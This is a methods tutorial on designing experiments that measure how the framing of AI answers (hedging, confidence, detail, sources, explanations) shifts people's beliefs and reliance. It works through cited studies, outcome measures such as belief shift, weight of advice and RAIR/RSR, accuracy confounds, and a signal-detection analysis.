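# How to design experiments that measure the influence of AI answers on people

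## What such an experiment looks like

In an experiment on the influence of AI answers, a researcher shows people answers from an AI system, varies some feature of those answers, and measures how their beliefs or decisions change. Usually the researcher keeps the answer itself the same and varies its framing, such as how confident it sounds, how much detail it gives, whether it cites sources, or what tone it takes. Influence means the change in a belief or decision that comes from seeing an AI answer, or from seeing one framing rather than another. The method comes from experimental psychology, where researchers have used it for well over a century and first ran into most of its problems.

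For example, a participant might read the claim "The Mekong is longer than the Danube", estimate how likely it is to be true, read an AI answer about the two rivers, and then estimate again. The answer opens with "I'm not sure, but" for some participants and with "Undoubtedly" for others. If the second group's estimates move further towards the AI's answer, the researcher would like to conclude that the wording caused the difference.

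### Why random assignment allows a causal claim

Without an experiment, a company's chat logs would be weak evidence that hedged answers (those with markers of doubt such as "might") make people follow an AI less. The logs might show that users who received hedged answers followed the AI less than users who received confident ones. But the system may hedge more on hard questions, and people may be warier about hard questions whatever the wording. Difficulty would then explain some or all of the gap.

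The ideal experiment would give the same person the same claim at the same moment, once in a plain answer and once in a hedged one. If Y(plain) and Y(hedged) are how far the person's view of the claim moves in each case, the effect of the wording is Y(plain) − Y(hedged). A researcher can observe only one of the two terms, but can estimate the average difference over many trials, provided that the trials with plain answers resemble those with hedged answers in every other respect.

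Random assignment makes the groups similar because a random draw that decides which wording participants see is unrelated to their education, mood or knowledge of rivers. According to UC Davis' *Randomized Experiments*, random assignment makes the treatment independent of every other variable, including those that nobody measured or thought of. Matching people by hand on education or age cannot do this, because it balances only the variables the researcher chose.

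The guarantee holds on average, but in a single small experiment the groups can still differ by chance. Frank, Braginsky and colleagues (2025) call this "unhappy randomization" in *Experimentology*, a textbook of experimental psychology. In the opening chapter, *Experiments*, they simulate a study of money and happiness in which one group sometimes ends up with far more friends than the other. The estimates scatter widely around the true effect when each group has one or three people, but the imbalance nearly vanishes when the groups are large.

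Random assignment also works within a single participant. Brown University's *A Puzzle of Sir Ronald A. Fisher* describes the statistician's standard example, in which a lady says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. She gets eight cups, four of each kind, in random order, and has to sort them into two groups of four. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone who is only guessing has a one in 70 chance of sorting them all correctly. The random order alone lets the researcher calculate these odds, even with one participant. In an experiment on AI answers, software can similarly randomize which claims appear with which wording, and in what order, separately for each participant.

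Randomisation cannot reveal or remove a difference that the researcher built into the materials. The *Experimentology* chapter *Design* describes a well-known case. Participants watched a ball roll behind a screen and pressed a key according to whether it was there when the screen dropped. Their reaction times seemed to depend on what an irrelevant cartoon character believed about the ball, and replications also found an effect. A later team noticed that an attention check, a key press to show that the participant was watching, came a few seconds later in two of the four kinds of video. When they removed the check or equalised its timing, the effect disappeared. An experiment comparing emphatic and hedged AI answers would have the same sort of problem if the emphatic ones happened to be longer.

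### The vocabulary

Textbooks use these terms inconsistently, so this section defines them. The examples come from one imaginary experiment, in which a researcher varies an answer's wording (hedged or emphatic) and whether it includes sources.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factor | A feature that the researcher varies | Whether the answer cites sources |
| Level | One value of a factor | "Sources present" |
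| Condition | One combination of levels | Hedged wording with sources |
| Item | One question or claim that participants judge | "The Mekong is longer than the Danube" |
| Trial | One participant judging one item in one condition | Participant 17 judges the Mekong claim after a hedged answer with sources |
| Within-subjects design | Each participant sees every condition | Everyone reads answers of all four kinds |
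| Factorial design | A design that crosses two or more factors so that every combination occurs | 2 wordings × 2 source levels = 4 conditions |
| Confound | Something that differs between conditions besides the feature under study and could explain the result | Answers with sources are also 40 words longer |
| Main effect | The effect of one factor, averaged over the levels of the others | Sources add 5 points of belief on average |
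| Interaction | A difference in one factor's effect between levels of another | Sources add 8 points to hedged answers and 2 to emphatic ones |

In a between-subjects design, unlike a within-subjects design, each participant sees only one condition. The last two rows of the table describe the same imaginary data. Someone who read only the main effect would overestimate how much sources help emphatic answers.

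*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) varied the type of explanation accompanying an AI's advice, whether the advice was correct, and how certain the AI was. Participants rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. The type of explanation had no detectable main effect on confidence, but the AI's certainty did. Confidence averaged about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. This difference of roughly a quarter of a point is statistically clear but small on the scale.

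### One study from start to finish

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment that has nearly all of these parts. They tested how the detail and expressed confidence of an AI response affect what people believe and how strongly they believe it. After a pilot, they preregistered the study, filing their plan publicly before collecting the main data.

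A low-detail response contained one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic, while a high-detail response contained two or more of each. Low-confidence responses hedged ("It is not clear"), high-confidence responses used phrases such as "Undoubtedly", and medium-confidence responses did neither. Combining the two levels of detail with the three levels of confidence gave six conditions, and every participant saw all six.

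The experiment also had two tasks. In one, participants played fact-checkers and judged factual claims from a pool of 120. In the other, they played members of a discussion board and judged opinions from a separate pool of 120, which the researchers had taken from a Reddit forum for contested views. The AI's factual answers were always correct, though participants did not know this. In the opinion task, the AI took the participant's side half the time.

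Each participant first answered a short survey and watched an introductory video. Every trial then followed the same steps:

1. The participant read a claim and set a slider between 0 (certainly false, or completely disagree) and 100 (certainly true, or completely agree). The slider would not stop at 50, so everyone had to take a side.
2. The AI response appeared below the claim.
3. The participant reported which side the AI had taken, as a check on comprehension.
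4. The participant set the slider again, with the first setting still visible on the scale.
5. The participant rated how much the AI had influenced the final judgement.

Two trials per condition in each task made 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 judgements, and an attention check brought the total to 25 trials. The software mixed the tasks and conditions in random order.

Wu and colleagues recruited 320 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They dropped six who failed the attention check and ten who scored below 50% on the fact-checking task, leaving 304 participants and about 7,300 judgements. Because the AI was always right about facts, people with low scores had probably resisted its answers. The second exclusion may therefore have removed some of the people the AI influenced least, though ten people are too few to shift the averages far.

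The main outcome was belief shift, the number of slider points by which a participant moved towards the AI's position. It averaged 10.6 points after low-confidence responses, 15.6 after medium-confidence ones and 13.2 after high-confidence ones. The researchers also fitted a regression, which estimates the contribution of each feature while holding the others fixed. Compared with low confidence, medium confidence added 5.84 points and high confidence added 3.42. High detail added 3.72 points, with a standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty) of 1.16, so a 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 6.0.

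Wu and colleagues call the 3.72 a main effect, but it may be the gain from detail among low-confidence responses only. That is what it would measure under the usual coding, because their model includes the interaction between detail and confidence and uses low confidence as its reference level. They found no significant interaction, so the average gain across all three confidence levels may well be similar.

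The researchers also recorded belief switches, trials in which the participant crossed the midpoint and changed sides. High detail made switches more likely, and so did medium confidence compared with low. High confidence had no detectable effect on switches, although it had increased belief shift. Averages hide the fact that participants moved between 0 and 25 points in most trials, while those who changed sides were in a smaller cluster that moved around 50.

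The comparisons between framings are strong causal evidence, because every participant saw every framing in random order. Differences between participants are therefore unlikely to explain the five-point gap between medium and low confidence. The total movement from the first slider to the second is weaker evidence, since no group rated the claims twice without seeing an AI response, and some people might have changed their ratings anyway. The comparison between tasks, 15.4 points for facts against 10.9 for opinions, is weaker still. The two tasks used different claims and a different pattern of agreement from the AI, and either could explain the gap. The study also grouped citations, facts and statistics together as "detail", so there is good reason to think the combination matters, but the results can't show which part does.

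### An invented study to work on

Suppose a researcher reads these results and wants to know whether hedging protects people from wrong answers, which Wu and colleagues did not test. The new study varies the wording of the answers (hedged, plain or emphatic) and their accuracy (correct or incorrect), which gives a 3 × 2 factorial design with six conditions. It uses 12 items, all factual claims like the one about the Mekong. For that item, a hedged correct answer might read "I'm not sure, but the Mekong is probably longer", and an emphatic incorrect answer might read "Without a doubt, the Danube is longer".

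Testing three wordings instead of two seems worth the extra resources. In Wu and colleagues' study, belief shift peaked at medium confidence. If they had compared only low and high confidence, they would have seen it rise from 10.6 to 13.2 and might have concluded that more confidence means more influence. Wording can also affect different judgements differently. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared scientific conclusions written as flat generalisations, in the past tense, or with hedges. Readers thought the past-tense and hedged versions applied less widely than the generalisations, but they rated the past-tense version slightly more credible and the hedged version less credible.

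Here is one way the invented study could come out, in points of movement towards the AI's answer:

| Wording | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Plain | 16 | 12 | 14 |
| Emphatic | 17 | 14 | 15.5 |
| Average | 15 | 10 | 12.5 |

The right-hand column shows the main effect of wording, with hedged answers moving people 6 points less than plain ones. The bottom row shows the main effect of accuracy, 15 − 10 = 5 points. Answering the researcher's question instead requires the interaction, which is the difference between hedging's effects on correct and incorrect answers. Hedging reduces the influence of correct answers by 16 − 12 = 4 points and that of incorrect answers by 12 − 4 = 8 points, so the interaction is 8 − 4 = 4 points. In this imaginary example, hedging does help, but it also reduces justified belief in correct answers.

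The researcher can calculate this only because every wording occurs with both correct and incorrect answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) included a condition that hedged all the wrong turns in a dialogue and none of the correct ones. Acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct turns hardly changed (79% to 74%). This is useful evidence about well-placed hedges, but it doesn't show how a hedge affects acceptance of a correct answer.

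Nearly everything else about the invented study is still undecided. The designer has to choose the outcome, which could be movement on a slider, a change of verdict, or a decision with money at stake. The designer also has to decide how many of the 12 answers will be wrong and what to tell participants beforehand about the AI's reliability. Someone then has to write 72 answers (12 items × 6 conditions), with the emphatic versions differing from their counterparts only in emphasis.

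The designer must also decide how many conditions each participant sees. If every participant sees all six, each condition gets two items per person. If each participant sees only one, that condition gets all 12 items, but from a sixth of the people. Showing everyone all six conditions requires a scheme for pairing items with conditions and ordering them, and a plan for participants who notice an obvious AI error on, for example, trial 3 and distrust the AI from then on. Some participants will already know which river is longer. Participants will also differ in how much they trust AI at the start, and the designer must decide whether and when to measure that. Ideally, the designer chooses the statistical model and the number of participants before the experiment begins.

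## Choosing what to measure

The right outcome to measure in the invented study of hedged, plain and emphatic answers depends on the causal question. To test whether the AI changes what people believe, researchers need to compare people who saw an AI answer with people who didn't, or at least compare the same person's ratings before and after. If they want to know whether hedging changes how far the AI shifts people's beliefs, they need to compare two wordings of the same answer. One experiment can address both questions, but it often provides much better evidence for one of them.

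### Matching the comparison to the question

A control group that rates the claims twice without seeing an AI answer shows how much ratings would have changed anyway. In the invented results, plain answers moved people 14 points and hedged ones moved them 8. If the control group moved 3 points towards what the AI would have said, the AI's effect would be 11 points for plain answers and 5 for hedged ones.

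The gap between the two wordings is 6 points whether or not the drift is subtracted, because both figures include the same drift. But the percentage reduction changes, since hedging cuts the raw movement by 43% (6 ÷ 14) and the AI's own contribution by 55% (6 ÷ 11).

A different weakness of comparing wordings is that it doesn't measure the AI's total influence. If hedged and plain answers both moved people 14 points, the study would find no effect of wording, even though the AI might be influencing people a great deal.

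In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) report several of these comparisons for one experiment they ran in spring 2024. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, showed them an AI recommendation, and let them revise their choices. The researchers randomized whether the recommended portfolio was aggressive or conservative and whether it came with a short rationale.

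To compare the groups, the researchers scored every portfolio on a scale where the conservative recommendation was 0 and the aggressive one was 1. The two groups' final portfolios were 0.368 apart on average (95% interval 0.303 to 0.433), so about 37% of the difference in advice showed up in people's choices. Because people were randomly assigned to the groups, this is strong evidence that the advice caused the difference.

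The before-and-after figures from the same experiment are higher. Participants who revised moved 51% of the way to their recommendation on average, or 41% if we include the fifth of participants who changed nothing and count them as zero. These figures use each person's own starting distance, so they needn't match the 37%. They also include movement that the advice may not have caused. Moving towards a recommendation is weak evidence of having followed it, because participants also moved towards the one they never saw. On the researchers' measure of distance, they ended up 0.11 closer to the recommendation they saw and 0.032 closer to the other, partly because the two lay in similar directions from most people's starting portfolios.

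The experiment tested framing by including or omitting a rationale, and this result is less decisive. The share of the difference that carried over was 0.412 with a rationale and 0.324 without. The gap of 0.089 has a p-value of 0.18, which implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.04 to 0.22. The rationale could have had no effect, or it could have increased the influence of the advice by more than half.

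### Agreement and switching

The simplest outcomes treat each judgement as a verdict, true or false. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the standard formulas for two of them:

Agreement fraction = final verdicts that match the AI's ÷ all final verdicts

Switch fraction = verdicts switched to match the AI's ÷ verdicts that differed from the AI's at first

If a participant judges 12 claims and ends up agreeing with the AI on 9, the agreement fraction is 75%. But if the participant already agreed on 7 before seeing the AI's answers and switched on 2 of the other 5, the switch fraction is only 40%.

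Agreement on its own can therefore make an AI look far more influential than it is. In Wu and colleagues' experiment on detail and confidence, participants agreed with the AI on 80.0% of the factual claims after reading its responses, but they had already agreed on 63.3%. For opinions, agreement rose from 50.0% to 65.2%. The gains were similar, at about 17 and 15 percentage points, but as a share of the initial disagreements, the net gain was about 46% for facts and 30% for opinions.

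### Movement on a scale

A slider also records changes that leave the verdict alone. The formula for belief shift, Wu and colleagues' main outcome, is

Belief shift = a × (final rating − initial rating)

where a is 1 if the AI says the claim is true and −1 if it says the claim is false. A participant who goes from 30 to 55 has a shift of +25 in the first case and −25 in the second. Both cases also count as a belief switch, which is 1 for any crossing of the midpoint and 0 otherwise, so a researcher interested in persuasion has to check which way people crossed.

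Belief shift is limited when people start near an end of the scale. Someone who starts at 95 can move only 5 points towards "true", however convincing the answer is.

Research on advice more often uses the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the gap between the person and the adviser that the person closes:

Weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Suppose a participant guesses that the Mekong is 3,500 km long, the AI's answer is 4,300, and the participant settles on 3,900. The participant moved 400 km of the 800 km toward the AI's answer, so the weight of advice is 400 ÷ 800 = 0.5. If the first guess had been 4,300, the denominator would be zero and the measure would be undefined, even if the AI's answer had made the participant much more certain.

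Initial guesses close to the advice also cause problems. Someone who starts at 4,290 and ends at 4,320 has a weight of 30 ÷ 10 = 3, and averaging this with the first participant's 0.5 gives 1.75, which describes neither of them. Researchers usually drop trials where the gap between the initial guess and the advice is small, or set weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. The second method treats every move away from the advice as no move at all.

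Researchers can instead fit one weight to all the trials by least squares, which gives trials with large gaps more influence. For these two participants the result is 0.50. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports both kinds of estimate and varies the minimum gap a trial must have to be included. With values cut off at 0 and 1, the average weights for two AI advisers and a human expert changed by at most 0.02 across minimum gaps of 1, 5 and 10 units. A check like this takes little effort and should accompany any average weight of advice.

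The measure also has a problem in framing experiments, because an answer such as "the Mekong is probably longer" contains no number, so the researcher has to assign one. If a researcher codes an emphatic "true" as 100 and a hedged one as 70, a participant who moves from 40 to 55 has a weight of 0.25 after the emphatic answer and 0.5 after the hedged one. The participant moved the same amount in both cases, so the framing effect would come from the coding. Belief shift avoids this problem because the researcher only needs to know which side the AI took.

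### Following right answers and rejecting wrong ones

None of these measures considers whether the AI was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that do:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to a correct AI answer ÷ trials in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct first answers kept ÷ trials in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

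A participant who is initially wrong about five claims that the AI gets right, and switches to the AI's answer on two, has a RAIR of 40%. If the same participant is initially right about four claims that the AI gets wrong, and keeps their answer on three, the RSR is 75%. Both ratios leave out trials in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because if the person's final answer is also the same, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

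Either ratio is easy to misread alone. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed and was right, people adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. They therefore gave in to wrong advice 20% of the time, not that much less often than they accepted right advice, so much of their apparent good judgement was a general reluctance to change their answers.

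The same arithmetic casts doubt on one of Schemmer and colleagues' own conclusions. Their participants sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake ones with an AI's help. Among those who saw no explanations of the AI's advice, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%, and the researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants adopted 28.1% of the wrong advice and 29.6% of the right advice, so they could hardly tell the two apart. (Signal detection theory offers a formal way to separate this ability from a general willingness to follow.)

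Researchers also disagree about what should count as a mistake. Suppose the AI is right in 80% of the trials where it and the participant disagree, and nothing hints at which ones. Always following the AI is then the best anyone can do, yet the usual scoring counts a fifth of these trials as over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from one's own, and over-reliance as a probability higher than a rational decision-maker's would be. It then calculates how much participants lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, and how much by following it on the wrong occasions. This is a better basis for blaming the participant, but "followed a wrong answer" is a clearer meaning of over-reliance when describing a single trial.

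### The same trials under every measure

In a hypothetical experiment, two participants judge the same four claims and start from the same ratings. The AI says that every claim is true and puts the probability of each at 90%, but claim B is false. One participant reads plain answers and the other reads hedged ones.

| Claim | AI's answer | Rating before | Rating after plain answer | Rating after hedged answer |
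|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 45 | 55 | 45 |
| B | Incorrect | 45 | 55 | 45 |
| C | Correct | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| D | Correct | 70 | 70 | 80 |

The measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final verdicts | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Agreement fraction | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Switch fraction | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Trials with a belief switch | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
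| Average belief shift | 5 points | 10 points |
| Average weight of advice | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| RAIR | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| RSR | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

The plain answers changed more verdicts, but the hedged answers moved the ratings twice as far. Accuracy did not differ, because the plain answers corrected one error and caused another. The switch fraction depends heavily on claims A and B, where a small change in rating moves the participant across the midpoint. It also does not count claim D, where the AI strengthened a belief the participant already held. Such cases are common. In 28.7% of Wu and colleagues' trials, participants moved further towards a side they already shared with the AI.

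A researcher who chose among these measures after seeing the data could report either wording as more influential, so researchers have to fix the main outcome in advance.

Common practice doesn't settle which measures to use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 10 RAIR and 9 RSR, while agreement, switching and under-reliance appeared in 8 each. Only one used the weight of advice. The review's appendix swaps the numerator and denominator in that formula, so it's a bad source for it. Twenty of the 22 experiments asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Most of these measures require this, but asking first may itself affect how people respond.

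Even when studies use the same term, they may define it differently. If the person and the AI are both wrong at first and the person sticks to the wrong answer, some researchers count the trial as over-reliance, whereas Schemmer and colleagues exclude it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses "appropriate reliance" for the correctness of the final decision, which others would call accuracy. Readers comparing two studies therefore need to check the formula behind each term.

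For the invented study, average belief shift seems the best main outcome, calculated separately for correct and incorrect answers, because it uses every trial and the researcher wants to know how far wrong answers pull people. RAIR and RSR would be useful secondary outcomes because they show whether the shifts changed any verdicts. But with only two claims per person in each condition, many participants will have no trial that qualifies for a given ratio, so the researcher would have to pool trials across participants.

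### Trust, perceived influence and behaviour

Many experiments also ask participants how much they trust the AI. Trust is an attitude and reliance is an action, and either can occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of someone who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

Their hotel-review experiment also produced such a split. When the AI highlighted the words behind its advice, RAIR rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, though the evidence for the rise is borderline (p = 0.05). Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) found a split in the other direction when panels of AI advisers were presented in a more human-like way. Participants rated the advice as more useful in some tasks, but on average they felt no more pressure to conform and performed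 no differently. A trust or usefulness rating therefore can't replace a measure of what people did.

The same goes for people's predictions about their own behaviour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) measures participants' stated willingness to rely on a system in later tasks ("intended reliance") and distinguishes this from actually accepting recommendations.

Asking people how much the AI influenced them is harder still, because they would need to know what they would have answered without it. Wu and colleagues asked this after every trial, on a scale from 0 to 100. In their regression, perceived influence was 6.0 points higher for high-confidence responses than for low-confidence ones, and 3.5 points higher for medium-confidence responses. Medium confidence had the larger effect on actual belief shift. It also had the highest raw average for perceived influence, at 63.1, compared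 with 61.9 for high confidence and 56.7 for low. Participants apparently noticed that hedged responses influenced them less, but their ratings don't reliably show whether medium or high confidence shifted their beliefs more.

The timing of all such questions matters. After the pension task, Choi and colleagues asked participants to compare their original portfolio with the AI's. About 27% believed their own had both a higher expected return and a lower risk, but this was true of only 3%. Those who wrongly believed this moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. Overconfidence might have made them ignore the advice, or, as the researchers acknowledge, they might have ignored it for some other reason and justified the decision afterwards. A question asked before the advice would at least rule out the second explanation.

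If the researcher cares about decisions, the experiment should include one that has consequences for participants, which moving a slider does not. In the pension experiment, participants earned a bonus of between 500 and 30,000 won depending on how their chosen portfolio performed in a simulation, so following bad advice could cost them money.

### When participants misread the AI

Belief shift also assumes that participants know which side the AI took. In Wu and colleagues' comprehension check, participants named the wrong side in 712 trials (9.8%). The researchers had sorted all trials into five kinds of change, and they then re-sorted them using the side that the participant thought the AI had taken.

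| Change in belief | By the AI's actual side | By the side participants reported |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed over to the AI's side | 21.0% | 23.6% |
| Became surer of a side shared with the AI | 28.7% | 32.6% |
| Became less sure, but still disagreed | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| No change | 22.1% | about 22% |
| Moved against the AI | 19.3% | 12.2% |

Moves against the AI fall by more than a third. They occurred in 75% of the misread trials but 13% of the others. Many people who seemed to defy the AI probably believed they were following it.

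That is plausible, but the reclassification can't prove it. The question about the AI's side was on the same page as the second slider, so some participants may have set the slider first and then reported the side that matched it. Others may have rushed through both. Misreading was also not randomly assigned, and people with weak initial beliefs were more likely both to misread the AI and to move against it.

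The remaining 12.2% doesn't measure defiance either, because even a move of a single point in the wrong direction counts, and some participants may just have been trying to reproduce their first setting.

Misreading was about equally common in all framings (246 cases after low-confidence responses, 218 after medium and 248 after high), so it is unlikely to explain the differences between them. Moves against the AI were more common after low-confidence responses (553) than after the other two (429 and 425). Hedging may therefore push some people away from an answer they have understood.

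The main analysis should keep the misread trials and use the AI's actual side. The wording of an answer may affect who misreads it, so dropping those trials could make the groups no longer comparable, despite random assignment. RAIR and RSR also use only some of the trials, but they avoid this problem because they select trials by the participant's first answer, which the wording can't have affected. A supplementary analysis by reported side is still worth including. It would be more informative if participants named the AI's side on a separate page before the second rating, although the extra question might make them read more carefully.

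## Controlling whether the AI's answers are correct

An AI's accuracy in an experiment can be unknown in two senses. Either the researcher never checked which answers were right, or the researcher knows but the participants don't, as in Wu and colleagues' fact-checking task.

Researchers usually choose not to tell participants how often the AI is wrong, and this resembles ordinary use, since people rarely know an AI's error rate. Not scoring the answers for correctness is a bigger problem. People usually accept right answers more often than wrong ones, partly because right answers fit better with other things they know. If one framing happens to come with more right answers, it will look persuasive even if the framing itself has no effect.

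### An accuracy gap that looks like a framing effect

Suppose a researcher collects real chatbot answers, sorts them into confident and hedged ones, and asks people whether they accept each answer. People accept 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and the wording makes no difference to them. But the chatbot is right in 90% of its confident answers and only 60% of its hedged ones. Acceptance then comes out as follows:

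Confident answers: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%

Hedged answers: 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%

The researcher sees a gap of 9 points although the wording has no effect. This false effect equals the gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers multiplied by the gap in accuracy between the two sets of answers, or (80 − 50) × (0.9 − 0.6) = 9. It disappears if the two sets are equally accurate, or if people accept right and wrong answers equally often.

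People who use this chatbot accept its confident answers 9 percentage points more often than its hedged ones (77% versus 68%). But rewriting the hedged answers in confident language would leave their acceptance at 68%.

Scoring the answers exposes the problem, because the researcher can then compare confident and hedged answers among the right ones (80% against 80%) and among the wrong ones (50% against 50%). But if the chatbot hedges more on hard questions, the confident and hedged answers will still differ in the difficulty of their questions. It is safer to fix the content of each answer first and then assign the wording at random. If a language model writes the materials, the researcher should generate each answer before having the model reword it, because an instruction to answer emphatically could change which answer the model gives.

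### An experiment that varied accuracy and framing together

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, varied correctness as a separate factor. They asked 308 American adults to answer eight factual questions with the help of "Theta", an AI prototype invented for the experiment. Each question had two possible answers; one question, for example, asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta's answer was correct or incorrect, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without links to three sources. This 2 × 2 × 2 within-subjects design had eight conditions, and each participant saw one answer in each. The software randomized the order of the questions and which question went with which condition.

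The researchers preregistered the experiment and ran it in August 2024. They started with 32 questions based on two children's books of surprising facts and kept the 12 that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer. For each question, they asked ChatGPT to explain why the correct answer was right and, separately, why the incorrect answer was right. They made the short versions by deleting the explanation. The sources came from the AI search engine Perplexity and were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong.

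Because every question had both a correct and an incorrect version, the difference between right and wrong answers cannot be due to the questions. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used a weaker design. Its 208 participants saw eight real predictions by a fact-checking model, half of them wrong, so the prediction for any given claim was either right for everyone or wrong for everyone. Participants used the AI's prediction 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. Some of that gap may come from the claims themselves, and with only four claims on each side, this could matter a good deal. The study's comparison between types of explanation doesn't have this weakness, since every group judged the same eight claims.

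The main outcome in Kim and colleagues' experiment was agreement with Theta's answers:

| Theta's response | Agreement when correct | Agreement when incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer with sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer with explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer with both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants didn't answer before seeing Theta's response, so these figures include people who would have given the same answer without it. Random assignment makes the comparisons between rows valid anyway. (Bare answers won more agreement when they were wrong because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

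Without explanations, sources raised agreement with correct answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with incorrect ones by 10 points. The 16.2-point difference between these effects is statistically clear (p = 0.002), but the 6.2-point rise alone is not. This is good evidence that sources affected agreement with correct and incorrect answers differently, and weaker evidence that they made correct answers more convincing.

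Without sources, explanations increased agreement with correct answers by 11.0 points and with incorrect answers by 4.6. Sources also made people more confident, whichever way they answered. On a scale from 1 to 7, adding sources to a bare correct answer raised average confidence from 4.55 to 5.50, and adding them to a bare incorrect answer raised it from 4.92 to 5.43. A researcher who measured only confidence would have missed the fall in agreement with incorrect answers.

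Participants opened a source in only 26% of the trials that offered any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so the sources may not have caused this difference. Careful people may have been more likely both to open a source and to answer correctly.

### The average effect depends on the share of right answers

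If a study reports one average effect of sources, that average depends on how many of the answers were right. Let p be the share of correct answers. For Kim and colleagues' responses without explanations, the average effect on agreement is

6.2 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 16.2p − 10 points

At p = 0.5, the share of correct answers in the experiment, this gives an effect of −1.9 points, so sources seem to do almost nothing. The effect is zero at about p = 0.62 and +4.6 points at p = 0.9. Researchers with the same participants, questions and sources could therefore report that sources reduce influence, have no effect, or increase it, depending only on the share of correct answers.

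For explanations without sources, the same calculation gives 6.4p + 4.6, which is positive at every level of accuracy, so the average effect never changes direction. When explanations are present, the effect of sources changes direction at a different level of accuracy. Sources then raised agreement with correct answers by 1.7 points and lowered agreement with incorrect answers by 5.9 points, so their average effect is 7.6p − 5.9, which reaches zero only at 78% accuracy.

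### Telling right from wrong, or just saying yes

A framing can increase agreement with right answers because it helps people recognise them, or because it makes people readier to accept anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s to study how well observers pick out faint signals, measures the two separately. Let H be the share of correct answers that people accept and F the share of incorrect answers that they accept. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

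d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, pronounced "d prime", measures how well people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It is zero when they accept both equally often. The response criterion, c, measures how plausible an answer must seem before they accept it, and a negative value means they lean towards accepting. Both formulas assume that the plausibility of right and wrong answers follows two normal curves of equal width.

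For bare answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment, z(0.672) is 0.445 and z(0.782) is 0.779. That makes d′ = 0.445 − 0.779 = −0.33 and c = −½ × 1.224 = −0.61. The other rows of their results give these values:

| Theta's response | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Answer with sources | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Answer with explanation | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Answer with both | 0.10 | −0.79 |

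Sources raised d′ by about half a unit and barely changed the criterion. Explanations mostly changed the criterion, making people more willing to accept Theta's answers whether right or wrong, though they also raised d′ a little. Even with sources, d′ stayed close to zero, so participants were still poor at telling Theta's right answers from its wrong ones.

These values are approximate because they come from percentages pooled over all participants. Suppose one participant accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, while another accepts 50% and 10%. Each has a d′ of 1.28, but their pooled rates are 70% and 30%, which give a d′ of 1.05. When people's criteria differ like this, pooling usually makes them look less discerning than they are. We can't calculate a d′ for each person from Kim and colleagues' data, because everyone saw only one answer per condition, so each person's acceptance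 rate was either 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite.

Calculating d′ is still useful for checking claims about discernment. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems and asked whether each answer was correct. They conclude that only one format, an explanation arguing both for and against the answer, improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants who saw it accepted 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones, for a d′ of 0.54. But participants who saw the model's full reasoning trace, the text it generates before its final answer, accepted 75.0% and 54.0%, for a d′ of 0.57. The two groups were about equally discerning, and those who saw the trace were just more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

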